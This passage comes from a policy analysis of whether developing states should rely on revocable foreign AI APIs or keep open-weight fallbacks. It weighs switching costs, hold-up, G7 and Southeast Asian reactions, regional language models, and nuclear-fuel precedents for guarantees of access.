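| School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 81.0 |
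| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4 | 40.7 |

The open model scores nearly as high as the closed one in mathematics but only about half as high on the last two tests, so a state should apply the rule to each task separately. ORF Middle East (2026) judges Chinese open models good enough for most business work, and Mozilla finds that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its finding fits the test results. Summarising clinic reports takes a person far less time than that, so a health ministry gains little from the closed model and could use the open one every day. The same government might still want the closed model for large software projects.

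Cyber defence is the hardest case. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

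Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries takes on an unacceptable security deficit. In the model's terms, this means that the yearly gap, a − o, is very large. If an open model were worth only 20 to a cyber defence agency, the gap would be 80 and the agency should accept a risk of up to 53 per cent.

But losing the closed model in the middle of an attack would also be unusually damaging. If that raised S to 600, the break-even risk would return to 13.3 per cent. Attackers using open models would still have theirs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

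Leicht's argument therefore supports buying the best model and keeping an open one as well. Woodward and Rogoyski call the weaker capability "a floor, not parity", and note that much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need a frontier model. A foreign buyer may also get less capability from the American models than CAISI measured, because CAISI ran them with some safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do.

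### Crises and growing dependence

A supplier government is most likely to withdraw access during a war or a serious political dispute, when the recipient may need it most. The rule so far doesn't account for this, because it treats a cut-off as equally likely and equally harmful in every year. Suppose instead that one year in ten is a crisis year.

| | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
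| Chance of a cut-off | 1% | 30% |
| Switching loss | 100 | 600 |
| Expected loss that year | 1 | 180 |

Over many years, the expected loss from cut-offs is 18.9 a year, which uses up nearly all of the yearly gain of 20. This is more than three times the estimate of about 6 that comes from multiplying the average chance of a cut-off (3.9 per cent) by the average switching loss (150), because cut-offs happen mostly when they do the most damage.

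A government can reduce this loss by moving its most important services early, but only if it has a fallback ready and gets some warning of the crisis.

Dependence also tends to deepen. A ministry may use a model only to draft letters in the first year, but five years later its staff may be unable to process a claim without it. If S rises by 30 a year, it reaches 200 in a little under seven years. A state facing a 10 per cent yearly risk of revocation then has an expected loss of 20 a year, which cancels the stronger model's advantage. By then, leaving voluntarily is expensive too, though less so than being cut off overnight.

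Keeping S low from the start, by writing software that works with several models and practising the switch between them, is cheaper. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, cutting S from 150 to 50 is worth 5 a year.

A state may also care about more than the average outcome. The rule treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 150 as no worse than a certain loss of 7.5, but a poor country with no spare budget may find the large loss much harder to bear. *Sovereign AI* (2025) models a planner with one parameter for sensitivity to risk and another for the weight a government gives to sovereignty over openness. That is realistic, but a government can justify almost any choice by picking the right weight. It helps to calculate a − o and h × S first, and then ask how much more the government would give up for independence.

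### Concessions without a cut-off

A supplier can profit just by threatening to cut off access. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side makes an investment that pays off only if the relationship continues, and the other then demands better terms.

Suppose a ministry has rebuilt its clinics' record system around one API and would lose S by leaving. The supplier, or the government that controls it, can demand concessions worth up to S, on top of what the state would have paid for the better model anyway. The concession might be a higher price, a defence contract or a promise to stop buying Chinese equipment. In the example, S is 150, or 7.5 a year for ever at a 5 per cent discount rate. A state with no fallback could face demands worth up to 1,600.

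The rule then needs another term, c, for the yearly cost the state expects from such demands:

**a − o > h × S + c**

If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a demand worth 60, c is 6. With a 5 per cent risk of a cut-off, the total expected loss is 13.5, so the stronger model is still the better choice. But a state that counts only past cut-offs will miss c, since a successful threat leaves the service running.

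A good fallback lowers both S and these demands. A state that would lose only 15 by leaving can refuse to give up much more than that to stay. The fallback can therefore be worth having even if no supplier ever cuts anyone off.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect supplier states to set conditions for continued access, and cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. These look more like ordinary terms of entry than hold-up, because the Emirates got a framework for a huge new data-centre campus in return. It would become hold-up if Washington added new conditions once the campus was running.

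Suppliers' threats to revoke access are not always believable, because carrying them out would cost revenue. This does little to protect a small customer, which brings in little revenue, or any customer when a government makes the demand, because the government does not lose the revenue itself.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how governments acquire this kind of power. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others by cutting them off (the "chokepoint effect") or by gathering information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which brings it close to hold-up. The difference is that a ministry can reduce hold-up by making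 its software portable, but no single recipient state can move the hubs.

Farrell and Newman argue that a government also needs suitable institutions at home to cut other states off from a network. The United States and its allies could cut countries out of the system that banks use to exchange payment messages. Washington could gather information from the internet but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from it. Frontier AI looked more like the internet until the June 2026 order moved it closer to the banking case. An API also creates a panopticon risk, since the provider receives every request. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines avoids this risk, which is a benefit even if its access was never in danger.

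Recipient states can change models more easily than banks can leave the payment-message system. A bank that leaves loses its connection to other banks, and a rival system is of little use until they join it too, whereas a ministry can summarise its clinic reports with a new model whatever its neighbours use. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives customers away, and that repeated coercion drives them away faster. Customers should leave model providers sooner than payment systems, as long as they can get the chips to run something else.

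## What do recipient states say and do about the risk?

If governments thought American suppliers would cut them off, we would expect them to have started paying for alternatives after June 2026. Several leaders complained that month, but complaining is easy, and buying servers or giving up a better model is stronger evidence of what a government fears. European governments have taken such steps more visibly than those of developing countries, though mostly with office software and data analysis tools rather than frontier AI.

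### What leaders asked for in June 2026

The US order against Anthropic came three days before the G7 summit opened in Evian, France. French president Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist", according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). He shared Washington's aim of keeping powerful models away from authoritarian governments, but said a lack of cooperation between countries could not be the answer.

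Macron sought European access to the leading American models rather than models that Europe could keep. A diplomat told Bloomberg that he planned to push for this access (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026), and he discussed ways of getting it with Anthropic's chief executive. On the summit's last day, he said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted both access and alternatives. He said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

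India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended as a guest and spoke in the session on AI. He argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, so access to frontier models should be "broad and inclusive". He said democratic nations should have these models to protect their power grids, banks and other critical systems. The text on his website, PMINDIA, mentions neither the previous week's order nor open weights. His four proposals were safety by design, common testing standards, cooperation against deepfakes and fraud, and a share of AI's benefits for the Global South.

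An American company could meet Modi's request with an API that Washington can still switch off. Taken literally, the request would help India, Brazil and Ghana but not Vietnam, which is not a democracy. India cares about independence in principle. According to IANS's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026), "National Sovereignty" is one of the five parts of MANAV, the vision for AI that Modi presented at India's summit in February. But at a meeting with the American president and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, he asked for more access and did not mention that it could be withdrawn.

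That silence is weak evidence that India is unworried, because a leader who wants something from Washington has good reason not to open with an accusation, and Indian officials may have been blunter in private.

### Declarations and national strategies

Most international texts on AI treat lack of access as the problem. One of the working themes of the February summit in New Delhi was "Democratizing AI Resources", which India's Press Information Bureau describes as equitable access to the basic resources for building AI. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The part of the resolution most relevant to cut-offs is its call for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. That phrase could cover a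 refusal to serve foreigners, but it sets no notice period and gives no state a right to compensation.

The African Union's continental AI strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, focuses on skills, data, computing infrastructure and African languages. Brazil's more concrete national plan, from the same month, sets aside about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) until 2028, partly for a much larger public supercomputer and models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese.

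Governments wrote all of these texts before June 2026, which helps explain why they wrote little about a sudden cut-off. The texts also serve purposes other than protecting against one. A Portuguese-language model built in Brazil would create jobs and research even if Brazil never lost access to American APIs, and it would be a useful fallback only if it were good enough to do the work.

### Replies to the rule of November 2026

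When the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in five named countries, Southeast Asian governments were mostly conciliatory. Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub and said, "We take our international reputation seriously". Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country was prepared and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports no public protest from any of them about a supplier changing its terms at three days' notice.

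All three had a reason to be careful. The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies this. Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of American investigators and found server racks with the chips missing. Malaysia announced its own checks on re-exported chips three days before the rule appeared.

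These replies concern chips and reputation and barely address access to models. They do show that a state can manage the risk of losing supply by giving the supplier fewer reasons to cut it off. For a small state, this may be more effective than a backup data centre, and it is certainly cheaper. But it works only while Washington's reasons relate to the state's own behaviour. For example, customs enforcement in Singapore, however strict, would not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June.

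The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the American licence rule for AI chips for not explaining why Brazil is listed with four Asian trading hubs. It suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a very large data centre. If so, Brazil's attempt to attract Chinese investment helped bring about the licence requirement.

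### Europe replaces what it can

France now requires civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. Germany's domestic intelligence agency is reportedly adopting software from the French company ChapsVision, and the German military says it will no longer use AI tools from the American company Palantir, according to *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*. On 3 June, the European Commission presented a package to support European chips, cloud services and AI.

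The Commission acted nine days before the June order against Anthropic, so it cannot have been responding to that order. European officials already had to consider the International Criminal Court's troubles with Microsoft and a strained relationship with Washington. The order probably strengthened a policy they had chosen for other reasons.

Europe has also moved fastest where American products are easy to replace, as with video calls, where a French service works about as well as an American one. Europe had no equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos, and the European Union was still asking for access to it to study its effects on security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says that Europe wants to depend less on American technology but cannot yet do without it. The break-even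 rule would lead to much the same division, because a small risk justifies leaving only where the foreign product is hardly better than the domestic one.

### Malaysia's one-day plan

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run AI at national scale on Huawei's Ascend chips, with a model from DeepSeek. She said Malaysia would have 3,000 of the Huawei units by 2026. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, cited the speech as evidence that a complete Chinese alternative had arrived. On 20 May her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

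On paper, this was the most thorough hedge any developing state had announced. Because the service would have run Chinese weights on Chinese chips in a Malaysian building, no American company could have stopped it. But Malaysia would have depended on Huawei for repairs and new chips, and the plan might have endangered the country's more valuable data-centre industry, which ran on Nvidia chips. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules, and Malaysia was still waiting to see what would replace the diffusion framework.

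The timing suggests that American displeasure, or the expectation of it, caused the retraction, though the Malaysian government never said so. A state that tries to protect itself from one supplier can provoke that supplier into taking the step it fears. Washington has since made this risk more explicit. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a draft American letter telling 35 partner countries that they cannot also join China's rival AI framework.

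This makes governments' actions harder to interpret. A government that builds no visible alternative to American AI may be unworried about losing access, or too worried about it to risk looking disloyal. Any government can still carry out the less visible parts of Malaysia's plan, because a ministry can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on Nvidia chips without announcing it.

### Regional models in Southeast Asia and Africa

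AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages. Its engineers trained the earliest versions from scratch, then switched to adapting open models, at first Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In late 2025 they released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Other groups in the region have also adapted open models. Thailand's Typhoon has used French, American and Chinese ones at different times, and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI started from American ones.

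The project and Alibaba mainly cited language as the reason for the Qwen version. Alibaba had trained Qwen on 119 languages and dialects, and the adapted model handles scripts that don't put spaces between words, such as Thai and Burmese, better than many Western models. It can also run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Neither reason has much to do with the risk of Washington cutting off access, since Llama and Gemma can also be downloaded.

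Still, the project has given Singapore much of the preparation that a state worried about a cut-off would want. Its engineers have moved their training data and tests between base models several times, so they know how long it takes and what breaks. In the break-even rule, this practice keeps the switching loss, S, low. They seem to have gained it by accident, while looking for the best base model.

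African governments, with fewer resources, have started from the same foreign models. In September 2025 Nigeria released a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English, which its engineers had built on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it fills about 4 gigabytes, so a good laptop could keep running it during a diplomatic crisis. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its models for Ugandan languages on Qwen.

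Work on the next version is much easier to interrupt. Sharma noted that African sovereign AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation also pay for much of the speech and text collection that models of African languages need. Grants can end as abruptly as API access. In February 2025, the United States stopped funding the household health surveys that many African ministries had relied on for decades.

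Few data scientists in Africa have their own graphics chips to fall back on. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions, in which only 1 per cent had graphics chips on their own premises and 4 per cent paid for them in a cloud. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools, which limit how long a job can run. The survey covers individuals, not ministries, which can afford more. But a ministry would have to hire its engineers from this group, and most of them have never run a large model on hardware they control.

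### Who uses open-weight models?

The most detailed evidence on actual use comes from science. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Dunivin then used software trained on labelled passages to distinguish model names from other meanings, such as "Llama" the animal, and models the researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. In tests, the software's classifications of use matched the training labels 89 per cent of the time. After another filter removed statements that someone had used ChatGPT to polish the text, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained.

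Dunivin separates papers that used one family of models from those that used several. Researchers who compare models will include open ones anyway, so the choice of a single family is better evidence of preference. Among single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, while open-weight families reached 44.0 per cent. Qwen alone had 22.0 per cent. Llama had fallen to 8.6 per cent from a peak of 12.0 per cent in 2025, and France's Mistral had 0.8 per cent.

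Chinese institutions produced about a quarter of the single-family papers in 2026 but accounted for 44 per cent of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. The next table gives Dunivin's estimates for 2026, adjusted for differences such as research field.

| Single-family papers | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Closed models (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
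| With no observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Outside China, nearly three-quarters of these papers relied on a closed model, and the rest were twice as likely to use a Western open model as a Chinese one. OpenAI blocked its API in China in July 2024, and researchers there use open weights far more than researchers elsewhere. Familiarity, quality in Chinese and good local support probably explain more of this difference than the wish for a model that nobody can withdraw. Llama would have met that wish as well as Qwen, yet researchers in China use non-Chinese open models slightly less than other researchers do.

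The study records which model family a paper used but not where the model ran, and a scientist who sends requests to Alibaba's servers can be cut off like any other API customer. It also stops in June 2026, so almost none of the papers can reflect the order against Anthropic. Repeating the study in late 2027 would be a useful test of the order's effect.

Figures on the general public support the same conclusion. DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had more than half the market in Belarus, about half in Cuba and over 40 per cent in Russia, compared with 11 to 14 per cent in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda. American chatbots are unavailable or restricted in the countries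 where DeepSeek's share is highest. In Africa, people probably use it mainly because it is free.

People who have lost American services, or never had them, turn to Chinese ones in reaction to a cut-off rather than as a precaution against one. The switch also makes them no safer from a future cut-off, because the DeepSeek app runs on the company's own servers.

### Fear, price, language or data?

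A ministry might adopt an open Chinese model because it fears a cut-off, but it might equally want to save money, serve people in their own language or keep its files in the country. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models need only be useful, available and widely adopted to change the global market, which could happen without any fear of a cut-off. It also reports experts' view that Washington's erratic export controls are hurting its effort to sell American AI abroad, so both price and fear of a cut-off may be leading governments to choose Chinese models.

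An observer could easily confuse these motives in India's case. In January 2025 its finance ministry told staff to keep ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices because the tools endangered the confidentiality of government data. The next day India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, which would address privacy concerns. Local hosting would also protect India against a cut-off, but the reason officials gave was privacy.

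The motives would lead a ministry to accept different arrangements, and this offers a way to tell them apart.

| If a ministry mainly wants | It would accept | It would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A low price | The cheapest service, including a Chinese company's API | Spare servers that stand idle |
| Good Hausa or Thai | Whichever model writes it best, open or closed | A stronger model that handles the language badly |
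| Control of its data | A closed model in its own data centre, even if the vendor holds the keys | Any model on a foreign cloud, open or closed |
| Protection from a cut-off | Open weights on a foreign cloud, if it keeps a copy and can move | A closed model whose keys the vendor must renew |

The last two rows are the most useful, because people often use "sovereignty" to mean both privacy and protection from a cut-off. Vendor-keyed systems sell well even though they offer only privacy. This suggests that many governments care more about where their data sit than about who can stop the model, or that they have not had the difference explained to them.

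Tender documents would be better evidence than speeches because they show how many points a ministry gives to price, language, data location and the ability to switch providers. Researchers could compare tenders from before and after 12 June 2026, or from states with similar needs but different relations with Washington. South Africa's relations with the United States deteriorated sharply in 2025, while Kenya's did not. If South African ministries now pay more than Kenyan ones for backup models, fear of losing access is a plausible reason, though South Africa is also richer. Another test would be whether customers return after an American provider halves its prices. Only those who had left to save money, rather than for safety, should come back.

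Without such evidence, price, language and data control explain the public record better than fear of a cut-off does. Most of the adoption described here began before June 2026, and until then no government had forced a frontier model out of service. Fear may play a larger part from now on.

### Two readings of AI sovereignty

Stanford FSI and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on this subject on 17 June 2026, five days after the order. The resulting memo, published by Stanford FSI, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better name for what states want. Hardly any of them hope to build everything domestically. They want to be able to choose, so the memo predicts they will combine foreign access with a domestic backup. The backup is usually made up of cheaper multilingual models, like those in Singapore and Nigeria.

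The workshop's participants thought foreign governments had mostly taken the June order as proof that the United States held a "kill switch", and had paid less attention to the dangerous abilities that Washington cited. They also saw states looking for leverage of their own, such as control of scarce minerals, cheap energy for data centres, valuable local data or a market too large to lose. A state may be able to threaten to withhold these only once, because the AI supplier will then find another source.

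The memo's account of what governments do is much less favorable. Many national projects lack clear funding and technical staff, and governments often have not worked out which tasks need a frontier model and which could use a "good enough" one. Some middle powers have talked about pooling their purchases to create a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal with Washington. The participants came from universities, companies and civil society, so the memo is better evidence of what specialists believe than of what ministers do. Still, its description of ambitions that exceed capacity fits most of the cases above.

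Brookings and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, reached a compatible view four months before the order. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and electricity through chips and data to models and trained staff, because a few countries dominate several of these layers. A state that tries anyway may waste public money on systems that nobody uses. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government would list its dependencies layer by layer and fix those it can afford to fix. It would also buy from several suppliers and write procurement rules and technical standards that let it switch between them.

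A health ministry in Ghana that summarises clinic reports through an American API could afford only a few safeguards against losing access. It could buy a few chips in advance, store an open model, and require by contract that its software work with either the API model or the stored one. The contract would probably do the most good for the least money.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions, which disclose the funding and say it does not influence their findings. The recommendation to keep buying carefully from abroad suits those donors. But the central claim is hard to dispute, because even the United States relies on Taiwan to make its best chips. A more serious weakness is that spreading the political risk in frontier AI means using both American and Chinese technology, and the draft American letter and Malaysia's retraction both suggest that Washington may punish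 a state for doing so too openly.

### How much protection have states bought?

Very few governments have shown that a ministry could keep its service running next week if its foreign provider stopped today. Europe has changed its video-call software and is subsidising its own industry. Singapore could probably adapt quickly, and Nigeria has a small model that would handle some language tasks. No developing state has publicly reported a drill in which it moved a working service from a closed API to a stored model.

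Cost does not explain very well why larger states, at least, have not done more to protect themselves against a cut-off. The national service sketched earlier, for 100,000 users, would cost about $3 million a year. One ten times as large would take about 3 per cent of the yearly budget of Brazil's AI plan. Governments that feared a cut-off as much as some of their speeches suggest could already have paid for such a service. A shortage of engineers is a better explanation, particularly in Africa.

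States may be better prepared than the public record suggests, because they can take the cheapest precaution, downloading and storing a model, without disclosing it. An official in Accra could do this in an afternoon without anyone outside the building knowing. Given what happened to Malaysia's announcement, a sensible official would not publicize the download.

Developing states do much less about the risk that a supplier will cut off their access than they do about cost and language. They mostly ask for more access to the best models, on terms that would let the supplier withdraw it. They have not refused stronger models over this risk, and the states with the most at stake, such as Malaysia and Singapore, have put more visible effort into reassuring Washington than into doing without it.

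## Which guarantees could make revocable access trustworthy?

Developing states mostly ask suppliers for more access, so they could greatly value a believable promise that the access will last. The closest precedent is nuclear fuel, which governments have been promising one another since the 1960s. A country that builds a reactor depends on a few foreign suppliers for decades, and those suppliers may stop deliveries for security reasons that have little to do with trade.

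### India's thirty-year promise

In 1963 the United States and India agreed that American firms would help build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. According to ThePrint, the United States also promised to fuel the station for 30 years. It ran on low-enriched uranium, which few countries could make. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* calls the agreement anomalous because other U.S. nuclear agreements reportedly did not guarantee fuel. India therefore had about as firm a promise of fuel as the United States gave any country.

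India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The US Congress responded with a 1978 law that ended nuclear exports to countries like India unless they accepted international inspections ("safeguards") at all their nuclear facilities. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at all its other facilities.

President Carter tried to keep the promise. According to a government statement to the Lok Sabha (1978), India's lower house, he told parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come, although the bill was already delaying a shipment. When the US nuclear regulator later refused an export licence, Carter approved two more shipments by executive order. The House of Representatives voted to stop them, but the Senate let them through by two votes. American exports of the fuel ended after 1980.

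India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house that a 1978 law could not affect a 1963 agreement, and that only one of Carter's two shipments had arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side, argues that India was itself in breach and that the United States could suspend deliveries until India promised to meet its obligations.

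Leaving aside who breached first, both governments had some legal support. Under international law, a state cannot use its own statutes to excuse breaking a treaty. But American law lets a later statute override an earlier treaty, so Rao could be right about international law and still get no uranium.

India got fuel for Tarapur by changing supplier. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over on the same terms. By October the French wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, and one member of parliament complained that India had waited years for French fuel for another reactor. France eventually supplied Tarapur. In 1993 it announced that it would stop, which some Indian officials saw as a ploy to make India sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). The Congressional Research Service puts the end of French supply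 in 1995. China and then Russia supplied fuel after that.

Spare parts were harder to replace. Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo on them forced India to run each reactor at 160 megawatts instead of 210, which cut the station's capacity by nearly a quarter.

India asked for more than another promise of fuel when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2008. Washington agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed anyway, to help convene other supplier countries to restore them. But President George W. Bush told Congress that these assurances were "political commitments" and not legally binding. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, for any reason, and can stop cooperating before the year is up if consultations fail.

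### A fuel bank that nobody has used

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in October 2019. Donors had pledged about $150 million for it. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says is typically enough for one full load of a large reactor, or three partial refuellings. The agency owns and controls the stock, so no single supplier state can withhold it.

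According to the IAEA, a member state may buy from the agency's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. India would have failed the safeguards condition in 1980, so the bank would not have helped it in the best-known case of a broken fuel promise.

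*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports that nobody had yet asked for any of the bank's fuel, according to the plant that stores it. The Times of Central Asia still put the stock at 90 tonnes in 2026. Even so, the bank may be useful, since a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer that has a reserve to draw on. But nobody knows whether the IAEA's board would release fuel over a great power's objections.

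Many developing states distrusted such schemes from the start. In 2004 Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee fuel to countries that gave up making their own. Countries without enrichment plants saw this as a request to give up a right that richer states would keep. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2006 the 118 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement declared support for Iran's choices about its own fuel production. When the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, no member voted against it, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

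The bank does not require its customers to give up enrichment, which partly answers the objection. A guarantee of API access would raise the same suspicion if a state had to promise not to build or download its own models.

### Where nuclear fuel is a poor guide

A reactor uses up its fuel. If two countries each needed a full load from the bank, the second would get nothing. A single weights file could serve every eligible state at once without being used up.

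But unlike uranium, a model loses its value in storage. The fuel that arrived in Kazakhstan in 2019 will work just as well in 2039. OpenAI's best language model of 2019, GPT-2, often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and hardly any ministry would want it today. Anyone who stored models for emergencies would have to keep adding new ones.

A cut-off also takes effect faster for API access than for nuclear fuel. An API provider can block the next request, whereas a nuclear plant can keep running on the fuel it has in stock. In 1982 an Indian member of parliament cited the prime minister's estimate that the Tarapur plant's stock would last until 1984.

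Suppliers can keep more control over uranium after delivery than over model weights. Inspectors can count uranium, and American nuclear agreements normally include a right to demand it back in certain cases. A state could return a disk of weights and keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that the state had kept none.

How many suppliers a customer can choose from depends on what it needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled dual-use nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This concentration matters most for chips. But several American and Chinese companies sell strong models, so a ministry that lost access to one could replace it much faster than India replaced its uranium.

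### Why a company's promise cannot bind its government

In April 2025 Microsoft pledged to its European customers that it would contest any order to suspend its European operations, in court if necessary. It also said it would keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it were forced to stop.

A ministry can sue Microsoft for breaking a contract, but the US government is not a party to it. If Washington orders the company to stop, serving the ministry becomes a crime, and the ministry could win money at most. Contractual pledges can't keep the service running, but they still have value. Chavez thinks they can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it.

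Microsoft's pledge to sue offers limited protection, because the service would normally stay off during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended the order. The pledge also concerns orders against Microsoft's European operations, so it might not cover sanctions on a single customer, such as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

Microsoft's code in Switzerland is more useful because a partner could run it. The partner would still need data centres and engineers who knew the system. American export rules can also follow American technology abroad, so Washington could threaten the partner too. Cloud software does not include the weights of the models that customers run on it. A good test would be for a European partner to rebuild a small service from the Swiss copy, without Microsoft's help, and publish how long it took.

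A company could instead promise to pay for the damage from a cutoff. A fair premium would equal the state's expected loss, which was 7.5 a year in the earlier example. The company could still pay after an export-control order like the one in June 2026, but sanctions on the customer would normally forbid the payment as well as the access. A state that fears sanctions would therefore need an insurer with no American business.

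Microsoft made these commitments to Europe, a huge market whose governments were openly discussing alternatives. Ghana would have trouble getting the same terms by itself.

### Limiting the grounds for a cut-off by treaty

Only the US government can promise not to use its own powers. Chavez proposes that the government cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of weights. It would normally have to give notice, name the law it was using and let the partner fix the problem, but it could act faster in a narrowly defined emergency.

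A full cut-off would come only after milder steps, such as slowing the service, and even then essential public services such as health care would keep running. By contrast, under existing rules the government can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

Notice is probably the most valuable part for a health ministry. In the state with 20 applications, each of which takes two engineers three weeks to move, 14 engineers working in pairs could move them all in nine weeks. A 90-day notice period would leave almost four weeks to spare, but in 30 days they could finish only seven applications.

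Chavez would first write the limits into individual deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives government backing to such exports, and later into law. An executive order would be too easy to undo, as Donald Trump showed when he revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

A statute or treaty is harder to undo, but Congress can still override one, as it did in the Tarapur case. Governments also nearly always reserve the right to protect their essential security, and they dislike letting outsiders judge when they may invoke it. In December 2022 the World Trade Organization ruled against steel tariffs that the United States had justified on security grounds. The United States rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs.

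Arbitration is also slow. A case against a state usually takes years, while the June order lasted 18 days. Some commercial rules let an emergency arbitrator decide within about two weeks, and a treaty could copy them. But an emergency exception broad enough for Washington to accept would probably have covered the June order anyway, since officials were worried about an urgent security flaw. The treaty might at least have required them to limit the order to dangerous uses, as Chavez recommends for restrictions aimed at a model's abilities.

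A treaty can still have value. The United States has told the United Arab Emirates that the Emirates will keep receiving American chips as long as they meet the agreed security terms, and officials have called that promise "ironclad". Chavez admits that the promise is not a law, but thinks breaking it publicly would harm the United States. That seems right when the promise is to a rich partner that Washington wants to keep. Breaking a promise to a small, poor state would do Washington less harm, unless the same treaty protected many states and a breach against one alarmed the rest.

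A treaty costs little money, but the supplier gives up some freedom to act, including some of the power it may want to keep to penalize a recipient for cheating. A recipient could test the arrangement early by taking a minor dispute, perhaps over a price rise or a blocked account, to arbitration and seeing whether the supplier complies with the ruling.

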